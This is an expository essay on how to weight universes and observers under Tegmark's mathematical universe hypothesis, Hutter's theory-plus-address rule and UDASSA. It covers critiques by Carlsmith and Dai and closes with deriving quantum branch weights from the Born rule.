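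Tegmark once thought that the three dimensions of space refuted his theory. If every higher number of dimensions were at least as habitable, he reasoned, the chance of living in only three would be virtually zero. He changed his mind when he learned of Paul Ehrenfest's result that atoms can't be stable in more than three dimensions. But the puzzle arose only because he treated all numbers of dimensions alike. With a weight that starts at one half for one dimension and halves with each further dimension, three dimensions would have had a probability of one eighth, which is too high to be puzzling.

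It is also unclear what to count, since a structure has many descriptions. One can define Boolean algebra, the logic of true and false, with eight operations or with just one, "not both", from which the others follow. Tegmark identifies a structure with the whole class of its equivalent descriptions, so counting descriptions would count Boolean algebra many times. Counting structures is difficult too, because any two unrelated structures together form a third. Our universe therefore exists both on its own and as part of endless combinations, and its inhabitants can't tell the difference. Tegmark accepts that this might matter for a measure.

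*The Beginning and the End* (2013) objects that Tegmark's hypothesis replaces one unknown theory with a space of theories that is just as hard to define. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) raises the problem of specifying a probability measure over all universes. It recasts the hypothesis in terms of probability distributions over the answers to mathematical questions, so that the mathematics behind a universe may itself involve chance. This gives probabilities within a universe but not the weights between universes.

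Tegmark argued in 2007 that cosmologists had not solved the corresponding problem for inflation either, so it had not been shown to be fatal to Level IV. Still, the missing weights undermine his claim that the theory is testable. In 1998 he compared its predictions to those of quantum theory. If a physicist prepares a silver atom with its spin in one direction and measures it at an angle of 3 degrees, quantum theory gives the unlikely result a chance of about one in 1,500, so seeing it would count heavily against the theory. Physicists cannot calculate such a probability from Level IV until someone chooses the weights.

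### Worlds whose laws fail

A mathematician could define a structure that matches our universe exactly until midnight tonight and follows different equations afterward. The definition contains no contradiction, so if Tegmark is right the structure exists, and its inhabitants have the same memories we do. We need some reason to expect we aren't among them.

Equal weights give the wrong answer. Suppose someone drops a stone every second, writing 1 if it falls and 0 if it doesn't, and has a million 1s so far. The next hundred drops have 2^100 possible records, or about 10^30, and only one of them is all 1s. If every record has the same weight, the chance that the stone falls on all hundred drops is about one in 10^30. The chance that it falls on the next drop is one half, the same as before the first drop, so a predictor with these weights would learn nothing from a million observations.

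Tegmark discusses a version of this objection in which critics say that some of his universes will contain miracles, such as water turning into wine. He replies that not everything we can imagine is a mathematical structure. Without its baggage, "God created Adam and Eve" is just a set of three elements with a relation linking the first to the other two. This rules out omnipotence, but the stone's record is only a string of 0s and 1s, so it has no baggage to remove.

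He also points out that the known laws already allow miracles with extremely small probabilities, and he doubts that a structure could have frequent miracles and still be regular enough for observers to evolve. The 1998 paper likewise requires any structure that contains thinking beings to be predictable and stable. These conditions exclude worlds that are chaotic throughout, but not the midnight world, whose observers evolved during billions of years of perfect regularity and need to survive only a few more seconds to see that regularity end.

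Tegmark uses similar reasoning to rule out one classical field theory as a description of our world, because almost all its observers would be disembodied brains that had formed by chance and were about to fall apart. The same reasoning would count against Level IV if the weights implied that most observers with our memories lived in worlds whose regularities were about to fail.

The usual reply is to give simple structures more weight. Tegmark suggests coding each structure as a string of bits and reading the string as the opening digits of a binary number between 0 and 1. The weight of a structure is then the share of that interval whose numbers begin with its code. The code 0110 covers the numbers from 0.375 up to 0.4375, so a structure with that code has a weight of 1/16. In general, a code of n bits gives a weight of 2^-n. If the same structure also has the code 10110, counting both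 raises its weight to 3/32.

Under this weighting, as under the universal prior, a law that breaks at midnight weighs less than one that continues. The combined weight of all possible breaks depends on how many bits it takes to introduce one, and that number depends on the code. Tegmark calls this dependence on the code a major concern and says there is no obvious candidate for the right code.

The hypothesis also does not explain why simple structures should weigh more. Tegmark argued for Level IV because it had no free parameters and no unexplained division between real and unreal structures. Unequal weights bring back an unexplained difference between structures, although it is now a difference of degree. The weights could instead represent a predictor's degrees of belief, which would avoid the problem. But then, as with Schmidhuber's ensemble, they would not require the other structures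 to be real.

### The restriction to computable structures

A structure needs a finite description to get a weight of 2^-n, and many structures have none. An arbitrary real number has infinitely many digits with no pattern, so a structure that contains such a number as a physical constant can't have a finite description.

Tegmark had another reason to shrink the ensemble. In the debate with Hut and Tegmark, Alford objected that Tegmark claimed to be both a formalist, for whom mathematics consists of what follows from axioms by fixed rules, and a Platonist, for whom mathematical truths exist to be discovered. Gödel showed that truth and provability differ, because any consistent set of axioms and rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Tegmark responded by proposing that only fully decidable structures exist physically. In 2007 he developed this into the computable universe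 hypothesis, under which the relations that define our physical reality are all functions that a program can compute in a finite number of steps.

Tegmark illustrates the requirement with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A program can search for a pair above any given number n, and it soon finds one when n is small. But if there is a largest pair, a search that starts beyond it will never end. Nobody yet knows a program that is sure to tell correctly for every n whether a larger pair exists. A structure would fail Tegmark's test if no such program existed for one of its relations.

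Tegmark's programs only have to define the relations in a universe, rather than compute its history as Schmidhuber's do. Tegmark suggests that a complete description of our universe and all its quantum branches might fit on a memory stick, and he finds it absurd that the stick's existence could make any of it real. His universes therefore don't need a Great Programmer to run them.

The restriction gives every remaining structure a finite description, which makes a simplicity weighting possible but doesn't supply one. The remaining structures form an infinite list, like the whole numbers, and ordering the list differently still gives different fractions. Tegmark hopes that the restriction might help explain why our laws are fairly simple, but every finite structure is computable, and finite structures can be arbitrarily large. The restriction also allows the midnight world whenever both its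 sets of equations are computable.

Tegmark acknowledges that the restriction seems to make some structures privileged after all, although he guesses that the excluded ones will turn out to be undefined and so never to have existed. He also acknowledges that it leaves the problem of duplicates, because no general procedure can determine whether two programs compute the same function. Allowing only finite structures would remove that problem.

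The most immediate problem is that virtually all successful theories of physics violate the hypothesis. They use continuous quantities, and a program can't even take an arbitrary real number as input. Schmidhuber faces the same obstacle. Tegmark considers replacing the real numbers with algebraic numbers, the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. These include 1/√2, the amplitude of each outcome of a fair quantum coin, and a program can always determine whether two algebraic numbers are equal. But they exclude π, and integrating an algebraic function often gives one that isn't algebraic, which makes it hard to solve the differential equations of physics.

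Tegmark also considers giving up the continuum entirely. The equations for fluids treat matter as continuous although it consists of atoms, and continuous space and amplitudes might likewise be approximations. No measurement in physics has gone beyond about 15 significant digits, so experiments do not rule this out. But he says it is far from obvious that there is a viable discrete theory to replace the existing ones.

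A simplicity weighting over computable structures would share a problem with Schmidhuber's ensemble. The whole numbers with addition and multiplication form a computable structure with a very short definition, so they would get a large weight. Schmidhuber points out that number theory can encode every computation. If an encoded world counts as containing its inhabitants, this one structure contains every observer that a computer could simulate, and its large weight does not help any of them predict what they will see next.

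## Counting the observer's location as part of the theory

The program that runs every computable universe is very short, and its output contains every computable observer, but none of those observers can use it to predict anything. One possible fix is to add the bits needed to locate the observer to the bits needed to state the laws. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, judges theories by this total. UDASSA, a proposal by Wei Dai, Hal Finney and Paul Christiano, applies similar accounting to single moments of experience.

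### From the geocentric model to a theory of nothing

Hutter arranges theories roughly by the size of the world they describe. The geocentric model puts the Earth at the center, and the heliocentric model makes it one of eight planets. Modern cosmology adds billions of galaxies, and inflation adds far more space than anyone can see. Multiverse theories add other universes, up to Schmidhuber's ensemble of all computable ones.

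Beyond Schmidhuber's ensemble comes an endless sequence of fair coin tosses. If the universe has a finite history, a long enough string of 0s and 1s can encode all of it, like a very detailed film from beginning to end. Every finite string turns up somewhere in an endless sequence of tosses, so the sequence contains our universe. The series ends with a sequence that doesn't even need a coin. Write the whole numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, and join them together:

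11011100101110111...

Writing the counting numbers in binary, one after another, gives the binary version of Champernowne's number. This sequence contains every finite string of 0s and 1s, and a few lines of code can print it. If a theory of everything only has to reproduce the universe somewhere in its output, that short program is a perfect theory.

The sequence made by writing the binary numbers in order, which Hutter calls a theory of nothing, is useless for prediction until someone specifies where in it we are. The string 1011, for example, is the eleventh number on the list, but eleven in binary is 1011, so the address is the string itself. The string also appears earlier, where 10 runs into 11, but such early appearances rarely shorten the address much. An address for our universe would therefore be about as long as a complete record of it, including the future we wanted to predict.

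He finds a milder loss at the earlier steps. A small child who thinks she is the center of the world has no reason to ask why she is this person and not another. The geocentric model leaves that question unanswered, and the heliocentric model adds the question of why we live on this planet. Astronomers accepted the larger worlds because the gain in prediction far outweighed a few new questions. The loss can also occur in a single universe. One can read Champernowne's sequence as one world in which everything happens somewhere, and its inhabitants would be just as unable to tell where they are.

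### Theory plus address

Hutter represents a theory as a program q that generates the universe. A second program, s, reads the universe and extracts one observer's record from it. He uses a video camera as his example of an observer, so s has to specify where the camera is, which way it points and what it can detect. A pair (q, s) is acceptable if its output agrees with the actual record so far in every bit. Among the acceptable pairs, the rule selects the one with the smallest

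Length(q) + Length(s),

and the rest of that pair's output is the forecast.

Most addresses are short. Picking one item from N equally accessible ones takes log2 N bits, so picking one place in 10^24 takes about 80. Hutter estimates 3 bits for the Earth among 8 planets, 75 bits for the Sun among the roughly 3 × 10^22 stars that have ever existed, and 33 bits for one person among 7 billion, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a straightforward program for the laws, meaning the standard model of particle physics plus gravity, would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest program might be a tenth of that. Even 2,000 bytes is 16,000 bits, so the address adds less than one percent.

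A universe with a thousand times as many places needs an address only 10 bits longer. A theory with the larger universe is therefore shorter overall if its laws are shorter by more than 10 bits. Hutter applies the same test to the astronomical tables available in 1600. The heliocentric model needs extra code to convert orbits around the Sun into positions in the Earth's sky. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one would be preferred only if its laws were shorter by more than the length of that code. Neither fits perfectly, so each model also needs a list of corrections for the data it gets wrong. The geocentric model's list is longer, and Hutter thinks the difference is enough to make the heliocentric model shorter overall.

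Under this rule, the program that runs every universe loses its unfair advantage, because an observer who uses it must also specify which universe to look in. The observer can do this by giving that universe's program q. The total length is then the length of q plus the length of s, plus a constant for the code that runs all the programs and picks one out. The ensemble is therefore slightly longer than the theory q by itself, and almost as good. The same reasoning applies to the whole numbers with addition and multiplication, which have a short definition but encode every computation. An observer encoded there still needs an address that singles out one computation.

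If the laws involve chance, the rule adds a third term, log2(1/P), where P is the probability that the theory and the observer program together give the record. P averages over everything the observer does not see, so a decay in a distant galaxy adds nothing unless it affects the record. This improves on specifying a universe's entire history, but a year's log from the Geiger counter still adds about 30 million bits, far more than the laws and the address together. The term is the same for all theories that give the clicks the same odds, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

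### Sampling programs at random

Hutter justifies preferring short theories with what he calls the universal self-sampling assumption. He supposes that all computable universes exist and that ours is equally likely to come from any program of up to L bits. As in Rathmanner and Hutter's argument about input strings, a shorter program leaves more bits free, so more of the equally likely programs produce its universe. Choosing uniformly among programs therefore gives the universal prior.

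Anthropic arguments often assume instead that you are a random member of the class of observers, which requires deciding who counts as an observer. Hutter samples from all locations, "living or dead", and eliminates those that don't match our record. A rock doesn't have our record, so it is eliminated without anyone having to decide whether it is an observer.

The assumption has a second part, that our location within the universe is random too, but Hutter's proof doesn't use it. To keep the argument simple, he considers only observers who see their entire universe, so s is not needed. The proof therefore supports the preference for short laws but gives no separate argument for the preference for short addresses. It also relies, as before, on treating the input strings of one particular machine as equally likely.

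Hutter mentions that choosing only the shortest theory has a further weakness, because nearly as many programs may support quite different forecasts. He notes that weighing all the consistent theories by length avoids this problem. UDASSA uses such a weighted sum.

### Applying the prior to moments of experience

Dai proposed UDASSA in the late 1990s on the everything-list, a mailing list for discussing theories in which every possible universe exists. Finney (2005) summarized it in *UD + ASSA* as the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption. The universal distribution is the universal prior, applied here to any pattern of information. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you should regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with those that have more weight more likely to be drawn.

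In this account, an observer-moment is a slice of conscious experience too short to contain any perceptible change. In his notes on the theory, *UDASSA*, Issa Rice imagines taking a snapshot of a brain and encoding it in a standard format as a long string of bits. The weight of the observer-moment is the probability that the universal prior assigns to this string.

Christiano seems to have arrived at the idea independently in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (April 2011), and he credited Dai once he learned of the earlier work. He points out that people usually apply a simplicity prior to universes and then use some other rule to divide each universe's weight among its observers. He proposes applying the prior directly to observers' experiences. If a brain with your thoughts exists in a simple universe, a program can produce those thoughts by computing the universe and then finding the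 brain in it.

Such a description consists of a universe U and an address x, and its weight is

2^-(ℓ(U) + ℓ(x)),

where ℓ(U) and ℓ(x) are their lengths in bits. The weight of an observer-moment is the sum over all the programs that produce it. Finney strongly suspects that programs of this two-part kind contribute most of the weight of observers like us, because a program that stored an observer directly would have to be much longer.

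The summed weights inherit a form of dominance. King and Ravid note in *UDASSA* that the likelihood ratio between UDASSA and any rival sampling assumption has a bound that depends only on the rival's complexity.

Finney also holds that only information objects exist, including numbers, programs, universes and observers. In *Summary of UDASSA*, a later version of his post, he calls the universal distribution the beginning and end of his ontology. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long critique of the theory, thinks this metaphysics obscures a simpler idea. A person can apply Solomonoff's method to their own observations while believing in one ordinary physical world, and the method must still weigh locations in that world.

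### When copies add weight

Suppose the laws take 1,000 bits, and two distant laboratories contain the same observer-moment, each with an 80-bit address. Each pair of laws and address has a weight of 2^-1080. UDASSA adds the two weights, so the observer-moment gets 2^-1079, twice what it would get from one copy. Hutter's rule keeps only the shortest pair, so the second copy would make no difference.

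If the next second brings a click in one laboratory and silence in the other, addresses of equal length give even odds of a click. If the first laboratory's address is 80 bits long and the second's is 83 bits long, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the first.

The second copy adds weight here because its location would have had an address anyway. Suppose a universe has 10^24 places with addresses of equal length. One copy gets 10^-24 of that universe's weight, and a thousand copies get 10^-21, which is equivalent to shortening the address by 10 bits. But if the thousand copies are in a universe with 10^27 places, every address is 10 bits longer, and their combined share is 10^-24 again. When addresses have equal length, the copies' share of the weight depends only on the fraction of places that contain a copy.

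Addresses could instead refer to observers directly, as in "the fifth brain to reach this state". Empty places then get no weight, and additional copies split the weight that a single copy would have received. The total depends little on the number of copies or their density.

Rice shows how much this matters in the Sleeping Beauty problem. An experimenter tosses a fair coin while Beauty is asleep. After heads she wakes once, on Monday. After tails she wakes on Monday and Tuesday, with no memory of the first awakening. The problem is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. If all three awakenings have addresses of the same length, the answer is one third. If the address instead uses one bit for the coin and, only after tails, a second bit for the day, the weights are 1/2 for the heads awakening and 1/4 for each tails awakening, so the answer is one half. Philosophers have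 defended both answers at length, and UDASSA gives either one depending on how the shortest programs work.

Rice adds that if the three awakenings feel exactly alike, they are the same string of bits. UDASSA assigns that string a weight, but the weight alone gives no probability for heads. Beauty also has to assume that her probability of being in a heads world equals the share of the weight that comes from heads programs.

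### Infinite space

An infinite universe may contain infinitely many copies of an observer. Like Tegmark's structures, these copies cannot all have the same positive probability. UDASSA avoids this problem because most of the copies are at places with long addresses, which get low probability. To see how the sum stays finite, we can number the places 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write each number in binary after a run of 0s that shows how many digits to expect. The number 5, for example, becomes 00101.

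| Places | Bits in each address | Weight of each address | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 to 7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8 to 15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

The combined weights halve from one row to the next, so they add up to 1 over the infinitely many places. If every place holds a copy, the copies together get exactly the weight of the universe, 2^-ℓ(U). The first million or so places account for all but about a millionth of that weight.

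With these weights, the even-numbered places get 1/4 of the total and the odd-numbered ones get 3/4. In Tegmark's ensemble, the fraction of even numbers could take any value, depending on the order of the list. Choosing an address code fixes the fraction, but another code would give a different one. The odd places get the larger share here only because place number 1 is so easy to specify.

The density of copies matters in an infinite universe too. If each place has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a copy, the expected share of places with copies is one thousandth, whether the universe has a million places or infinitely many. A universe therefore gets no extra weight just for being infinite.

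The number of bits needed to specify a particular place grows slowly with its remoteness. A moment at a time step whose number has 56 patternless digits needs an address of about 185 bits. Some defenders hope that long addresses will also keep the weight of Boltzmann brains low. These are observers that form by chance and quickly fall apart.

### A computer two atoms thick

Christiano uses UDASSA to resolve a puzzle about simulated minds. Imagine a computer whose parts are all two atoms thick, running a simulation of you. Someone slices it into two computers, each one atom thick, that both keep running the same simulation. If two computers count twice as much as one, the slicing doubled your weight, but it is hard to say when the doubling happened, because the layers may have been able to run independently before the cut or may still touch afterward. If the slicing changed nothing, the thick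 computer must already have counted twice as much as a thin one.

UDASSA supports the second answer, at least if addresses pick out physical places. Suppose the address of one layer takes 90 bits. Two such addresses lead to the simulation on the thick computer, giving it an address weight of 2 × 2^-90. After the cut, one address leads to each thin computer, so the total weight is still 2 × 2^-90.

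Under UDASSA, a simulated mind's weight depends on the hardware that runs it. Christiano therefore gives up substrate independence, the principle that a simulated mind counts the same whatever it runs on. He welcomes this, because he found that his earlier views about simulations contradicted one another. Dai objected with an example in which you live on a two-atom computer and must either move to a one-atom computer or toss a coin that decides whether the simulation shuts down. Both options halve the expected weight of your future moments, so they seem equally bad under UDASSA. Carlsmith adds that you would have reason to pay a lot to keep your computer's wires thick, although you presumably could not detect the thinning from inside the simulation.

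The objection is weaker if the address is a program that finds the computer at an early time and then follows it, rather than a set of coordinates. Suppose a coin landing heads causes the computer to lose a layer. With coordinates, two addresses lead to tails for every one that leads to heads, so you should expect tails with probability two thirds. The tracking program can follow the computer through the loss of a layer with almost no extra bits, so the odds stay close to even. It needs an extra bit only if the computer splits into two working halves, to specify which half to follow. This version avoids the strange preference for thick wires, and slicing still creates no weight. Whether it is the right version depends on which kind of address is shorter, which nobody knows.

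### Whether programs divide into a world and an address

All these calculations assume that the shortest programs for an observer-moment compute a world and then find the observer in it. Carlsmith separates this into two assumptions. The first is that the computation simulates a world and then extracts an observer's data from it. The second is that the program's text has one part for the world and another for the address. He thinks the first is more likely to be true, but he has found little explicit argument for either.

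A commenter on Christiano's post objected that the prior should favor solipsism. Any program that outputs a world and a pointer to your mental state also outputs the mental state, so the program could describe the mental state alone. Christiano replied that describing the world is a step in the shortest program for the mental state. On Hutter's rough figures, the laws and the address take about 16,100 bits, or two kilobytes, and a brain state surely contains much more information than that. In Hutter's version the observations cover a lifetime, and he suggests that if the best pair has a nontrivial q, this might be evidence for an objective reality.

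The comparison is closer than it looks, because the address may also have to specify the outcomes of many quantum events. The same commenter compared this to the Library of Babel, which contains every possible book, so that giving a book's location takes as many symbols as copying it out. He also doubted that a full universe and a literal listing were the only candidates. A compressed description might amount to a small, simple world that contains your thoughts and little else. He could not justify an answer either way on whether the mental state of Socrates implies general relativity and quantum mechanics. This worry is more serious for UDASSA than for Hutter, since a single observer-moment contains only what the observer perceives and remembers at that moment.

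Carlsmith's example against dividing the text uses the world's program twice. The machine runs the program to generate the world, then reads the same bits as a coordinate and goes to that location. An observer there has a very short address, even though the coordinate may be an enormous number.

By a standard theorem, the shortest program for a world U and a location x together is as long, up to a constant, as the shortest program for U plus the shortest program that finds x given the first program. Combining the two therefore saves at most a constant number of bits, provided that the address can reuse the world's program. Carlsmith's example involves such reuse. The theorem doesn't cover programs that produce the observations without specifying a world and location.

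Two-part programs always contribute their weight, so the sums above give a minimum weight for each observer-moment. But these minimums don't determine the odds between two observer-moments, which a predictor needs.

Carlsmith reports that in conversation, Christiano said he does not straightforwardly endorse the division into world and address and did not intend his writing to be read that way. Carlsmith says another person present reacted with alarm at having built a whole worldview on the misreading. Carlsmith's report fits Christiano's 2011 comments in the discussion of *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, where he said that he applied the complexity prior to a subjective state, not to a world with a marked location. He also said that UDASSA had serious shortcomings and that its choice of a notion of complexity was unacceptably arbitrary, but that he knew of no other framework he would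 be comfortable using for a real decision.

### Places that are easy to find

If short addresses carry more weight, you should expect to be someone who is easy to find. Carlsmith calls this soul magnetism. He imagines a million identical people, all named Joe, in rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. Their addresses differ only in the room number, which is written in binary. The machine reads three kinds of symbol, so each extra digit divides the weight by 3. In binary, 10 is 1010, which is three digits longer than 1, so you are 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10.

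He turns this into a bet. You wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of any other awakening, and each time someone offers you a bet that wins you $30 if you are in room 1 and loses you $70 if you are in room 2. Room 2 is 10 in binary, so its weight is a third of room 1's and you give room 1 a probability of 75%. The bet has an expected value of 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70, or $5, so you accept. But you also accept in room 2, so you always lose $40 in total over the two awakenings.

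Real addresses could use landmarks, though not door numbers. Suppose it takes 40 bits to specify a certain black hole and 30 more to specify a place near it, while specifying the same place directly takes 80. The shortcut saves 10 bits, so people near the black hole get about a thousand times as much weight as people elsewhere. Christiano accepts that the theory predicts effects like this, but he doubts they are large for black holes, because "supermassive black hole" is itself complicated to define. Rice finds it odder still that your weight would change as you walked around a park, since some positions take fewer bits to specify than others.

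Defenders can reply that in an infinite universe, any theory that gives its observers ordinary probabilities must give some of them more weight than others. Carlsmith agrees, and considers this the best reason to tolerate soul magnetism. In a finite universe, the inequality also affects relatively few individuals. A typical number up to a million takes about 20 bits to specify, and fewer than about one in a thousand can have an address more than 10 bits shorter. Most of the Joes therefore have fairly similar weights, as ordinary reasoning would suggest. Still, the few rooms with unusually short addresses may have a large share of the total weight, and nothing about the Joe in room 1 justifies his larger share.

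Carlsmith also sees a conflict between defenders' desire to avoid a bias toward crowded cosmologies and their desire to treat observers equally. Steep penalties on long addresses stop a predictor from favoring a cosmology merely because it contains more copies of that predictor. Gentler penalties treat observers more equally but bring the bias back. Some defenders read the weights as degrees of caring rather than probabilities, but Carlsmith replies that caring less about someone because of their room number is no easier to justify.

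### Verdicts that nobody can calculate

Carlsmith uses a deliberately cluttered case to show how little anyone can derive from UDASSA. God tosses a coin. After heads, he creates ten identical people in ten rooms, numbered from left to right with the first ten primes. The rooms also contain hats that get larger from right to left, and pigeons sit on some of the hats. After tails, he creates ninety people in a similar arrangement. A rule that weights all hundred possible people equally gives heads a probability of one tenth. A rule that first fixes each world's probability and then divides it among the people there gives heads a probability of one half. To apply UDASSA, one would need to know whether the shortest addresses use the primes, the hats, the pigeons or something nobody has thought of.

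If we have no reason to think that any of the ten people in the heads world has a shorter address than the others, we can treat them alike. But this doesn't settle the odds between heads and tails, or between the inhabitants of an infinite world, which are the cases UDASSA was supposed to help with. The conclusion about the thick computer also depends on a guess, that addresses pick out atoms or places. If they pick out computers or patterns of cause and effect instead, thickness wouldn't matter.

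All ideal methods of reasoning are hard to follow exactly, so difficulty alone is a weak objection. Carlsmith argues that this case is worse than most. Someone who roughly updates on a negative Covid test is doing a simplified version of the ideal calculation, and it is useful for the same reason the ideal one is, but guessing at the shortest address resembles no part of the calculation it replaces. That seems right for addresses, although the objection has less force against the weights of laws, because physicists can at least write down candidate laws and compare their lengths.

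Finney's principle also makes it puzzling that you are an observer at all. He concedes that it seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3, which has a very short description and so a very large weight. He proposes considering only objects similar to us in nature and complexity. This requires deciding who counts, which Hutter had avoided. A predictor who conditions on an actual record also avoids it, because no program that prints the number 3 prints the record. But that predictor is applying Solomonoff's method to a record and doesn't use the random draw from all observer-moments.

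### Why Dai gave the view up

Dai gave his reasons in two messages to the everything-list in September 2007, later reposted as *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. In the first, he argues against the idea of a random draw with a thought experiment. A mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer you cannot escape from. He throws a fair ten-sided die and asks whether it landed on 0, and he will support your family if you answer correctly. If the die lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer, and all the copies give the same answer.

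There are then 91 copies of you in the world where the die landed on 0 and one in each of the nine other worlds. If you are a random draw from these hundred, the probability that the die landed on 0 is 0.91. Yet Dai would answer no, because that answer supports his family in nine times as many worlds, and the number of copies doesn't affect the outcome he cares about. He concludes that a decision should depend on the weights of its outcomes, not on the weight of one's own observer-moment.

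Two replies appeared under the repost. One is that each extra copy needs about log2(90), or 6.5, more bits in its address. The copies would then share the original weight, and the probability of 0 would remain at 0.1. The Sleeping Beauty problem involves the same choice between adding and sharing weight. The other reply is that 0.91 is the right probability of finding yourself in the world where the die landed on 0, but "no" remains the better answer because the family receives support once per world, however many copies win the bet. On this view, the probability doesn't guide the decision by itself.

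In his second message, *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) argues against the universal distribution. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own distribution, and he cannot imagine what would justify treating one of them as uniquely suitable. He also came to see computation as only a small part of mathematics. Unless we can be sure that structures no program can compute do not exist, a measure has to give them some weight. He tried giving each set a weight that decreases with the length of its description in a formal set theory. But there are many formal set theories, and some conceivable things, such as a device that could determine the truth of every statement of set theory, may not be sets at all.

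Dai also sees a practical danger. An AI built to reason with UDASSA might remain convinced that uncomputable phenomena cannot exist, whatever evidence it saw. Bruno Marchal, replying in the same thread, was not worried, because even a simple formal system for arithmetic can prove that uncomputable things exist. But a system can prove theorems about uncomputable functions and still have a prior that gives no weight to worlds whose laws require such functions.

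Dai also objects that UDASSA weighs observer-moments one at a time and doesn't link them into a life, which matters directly for prediction. Suppose a machine copies you now and then copies the copy an hour later, so that three people remember being you. The probability you should assign to ending up as the original is one half if you follow the splits in order, but one third if you count the people at the end. UDASSA gives the weight of each of the three final moments, but no rule for turning those weights into an expectation about what will happen to you. Finney had acknowledged in 2005 that the passage of time was a problem, and left it open.

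Dai moved on to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy with the best outcomes across all the worlds it may affect, without needing a probability of being any particular observer. He still thought UDASSA could serve as a stepping stone, because people find it more intuitive than updateless decision theory. He was not sure that any human could reason in the more general way.

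## How quantum branches get their weight

On the Everett interpretation, an observer's address has to specify a branch as well as a place. Specifying one place out of 10^24 takes a fixed length of about 80 bits, but the branch part grows with every measurement. The number of bits each outcome adds determines how strongly a predictor expects to see it. The usual code takes these lengths from the Born rule, so anyone who uses it needs a separate reason to accept that rule.

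### From branch weight to bits

A program for an observer in such a universe could start from the initial quantum state, compute the state at a later time, and then read further bits that pick out one branch and a region within it. An efficient way to choose those bits is to assign each branch a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with length equal to the branch's weight. The weights add up to 1, so the segments fill the line exactly. A string of n bits, read as the first binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, covers an interval of length 2^-n. The string picks out a branch if its whole interval lies inside that branch's segment.

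An interval of length 2^-n can fit inside a stretch of length w only if 2^-n is no larger than w. The address therefore needs at least

log2(1/w) = −log2(w)

bits. The stretches rarely begin and end where the binary intervals do, so the shortest address may be longer than this, but always by less than two bits. A program that specifies a thousand outcomes with one address incurs the excess only once. If coin tosses supply the bits, the resulting number falls in the branch's stretch with probability w, so all the addresses of a branch together have a weight of exactly w.

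A fair quantum coin gives each result a weight of 1/2. Ten flips produce 1,024 branches, each with a weight of 1/1,024. The address of one branch therefore takes log2(1,024) = 10 bits, one for each flip.

Now suppose a measurement has two outcomes, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The common outcome adds 0.15 bits to the address and the rare one adds 3.32, for a weighted average of 0.47 bits. If 1,000 such measurements give the common outcome 900 times and the rare one 100 times, the address takes about 137 + 332 = 469 bits.

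These lengths are compatible with the universal prior, even though it favors records with short descriptions. A fair coin is a very simple law, so a predictor who has seen enough flips gives it nearly all the weight and keeps only a slight preference for patterned records such as long runs of heads. The post *Born rule or universal prior?* suggested that someone who uses the prior should expect a million quantum coin flips to have a description of substantially less than a million bits, but its author later accepted that the post was wrong.

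The derivation used the Born rule at the start by making each stretch as long as the squared amplitude. Dividing the line differently would give different addresses. No other code gives a shorter average address, but that average already counts each branch in proportion to its weight. If the common and rare outcomes mattered equally, the best code would use one bit for each. The formula −log2(w) therefore translates the Born rule into bits without giving a reason to believe it.

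### Counting branches equally

The obvious alternative gives every branch an equal stretch of the line. After 1,000 of the biased measurements there are 2^1000 possible records, and each gets a 1,000-bit address regardless of its amplitude. Most of these records have a roughly even mix of outcomes, so a predictor who counts branches equally expects about 500 common outcomes. One who uses the Born rule expects about 900, which is what experimenters find. Fewer than one record in 10^161 contains 900 or more common outcomes, so our laboratory results would be extraordinarily unlikely if every branch counted equally.

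Equal counting also assumes a definite number of branches. Wallace (2026) argues in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* that there isn't one, even approximately. Decoherence has no sharp boundary, so the number of branches depends on how finely a physicist describes the world. 100 branches may become 10,000 in a finer description, and there is no reason to expect the ratios between different kinds of branch to stay the same. Total branch weight doesn't have this problem, since dividing a branch more finely leaves the sum of the squared amplitudes unchanged.

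### Christiano's three procedures

In a separate post on UDASSA, also from 2011, Christiano treats the choice between such rules as a choice between programs. UDASSA already needs a procedure for extracting an observer from the universe, and in a quantum universe that procedure must include a way to sample from the quantum state. He compares three ways to do this sampling.

Procedure A computes the quantum state at a given time and samples a classical configuration, a definite arrangement of the world, with probability proportional to its squared amplitude. Procedure B does the same with the amplitude's absolute value, since the amplitude itself can be negative or complex. Under either procedure, an experience gets weight in proportion to the number of random strings that lead the procedure to it.

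The amplitudes for the biased measurement are about 0.949 and 0.316, a ratio of 3 to 1, so B gives the common outcome a probability of 75%. The table compares the resulting codes on a record with 900 common outcomes and 100 rare ones.

| Rule | Probability of common outcome | Expected number in 1,000 | Address of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 50% | 500 | 1,000 bits |
| Procedure B | 75% | 750 | 574 bits |
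| Procedure A | 90% | 900 | 469 bits |

The record is about 105 bits shorter under A than under B, so it shifts the odds by a factor of about 2^105 in favor of A. Even if the program for A were a few dozen bits longer, this one experiment would more than offset that. Christiano's own example is the behavior of stars, which is typical under A and almost impossible under B. He concludes that A describes our experiences far better than B, in the same sense that quantum mechanics describes them better than classical physics.

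Procedure C uses B to find a branch in which a physicist is about to run an experiment, then uses A to sample what the physicist sees afterward. The opposite switch is a bigger problem for a predictor. If A accounts for the whole record so far and B takes over for the next measurement, past data can't rule that out. Christiano's answer to any such switch is that the program has to specify when it happens, which makes the program longer, as would a law of physics that changed for one experiment.

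He also suspects that A is simpler than B. As a quantum state evolves, its squared amplitudes always add up to 1, but the unsquared sizes don't. A fair coin flip turns one branch of amplitude 1 into two of amplitude 0.71, which raises the unsquared total from 1 to 1.41. B therefore has to rescale its probabilities at each moment, and in an infinite universe the total is infinite, so no rescaling works.

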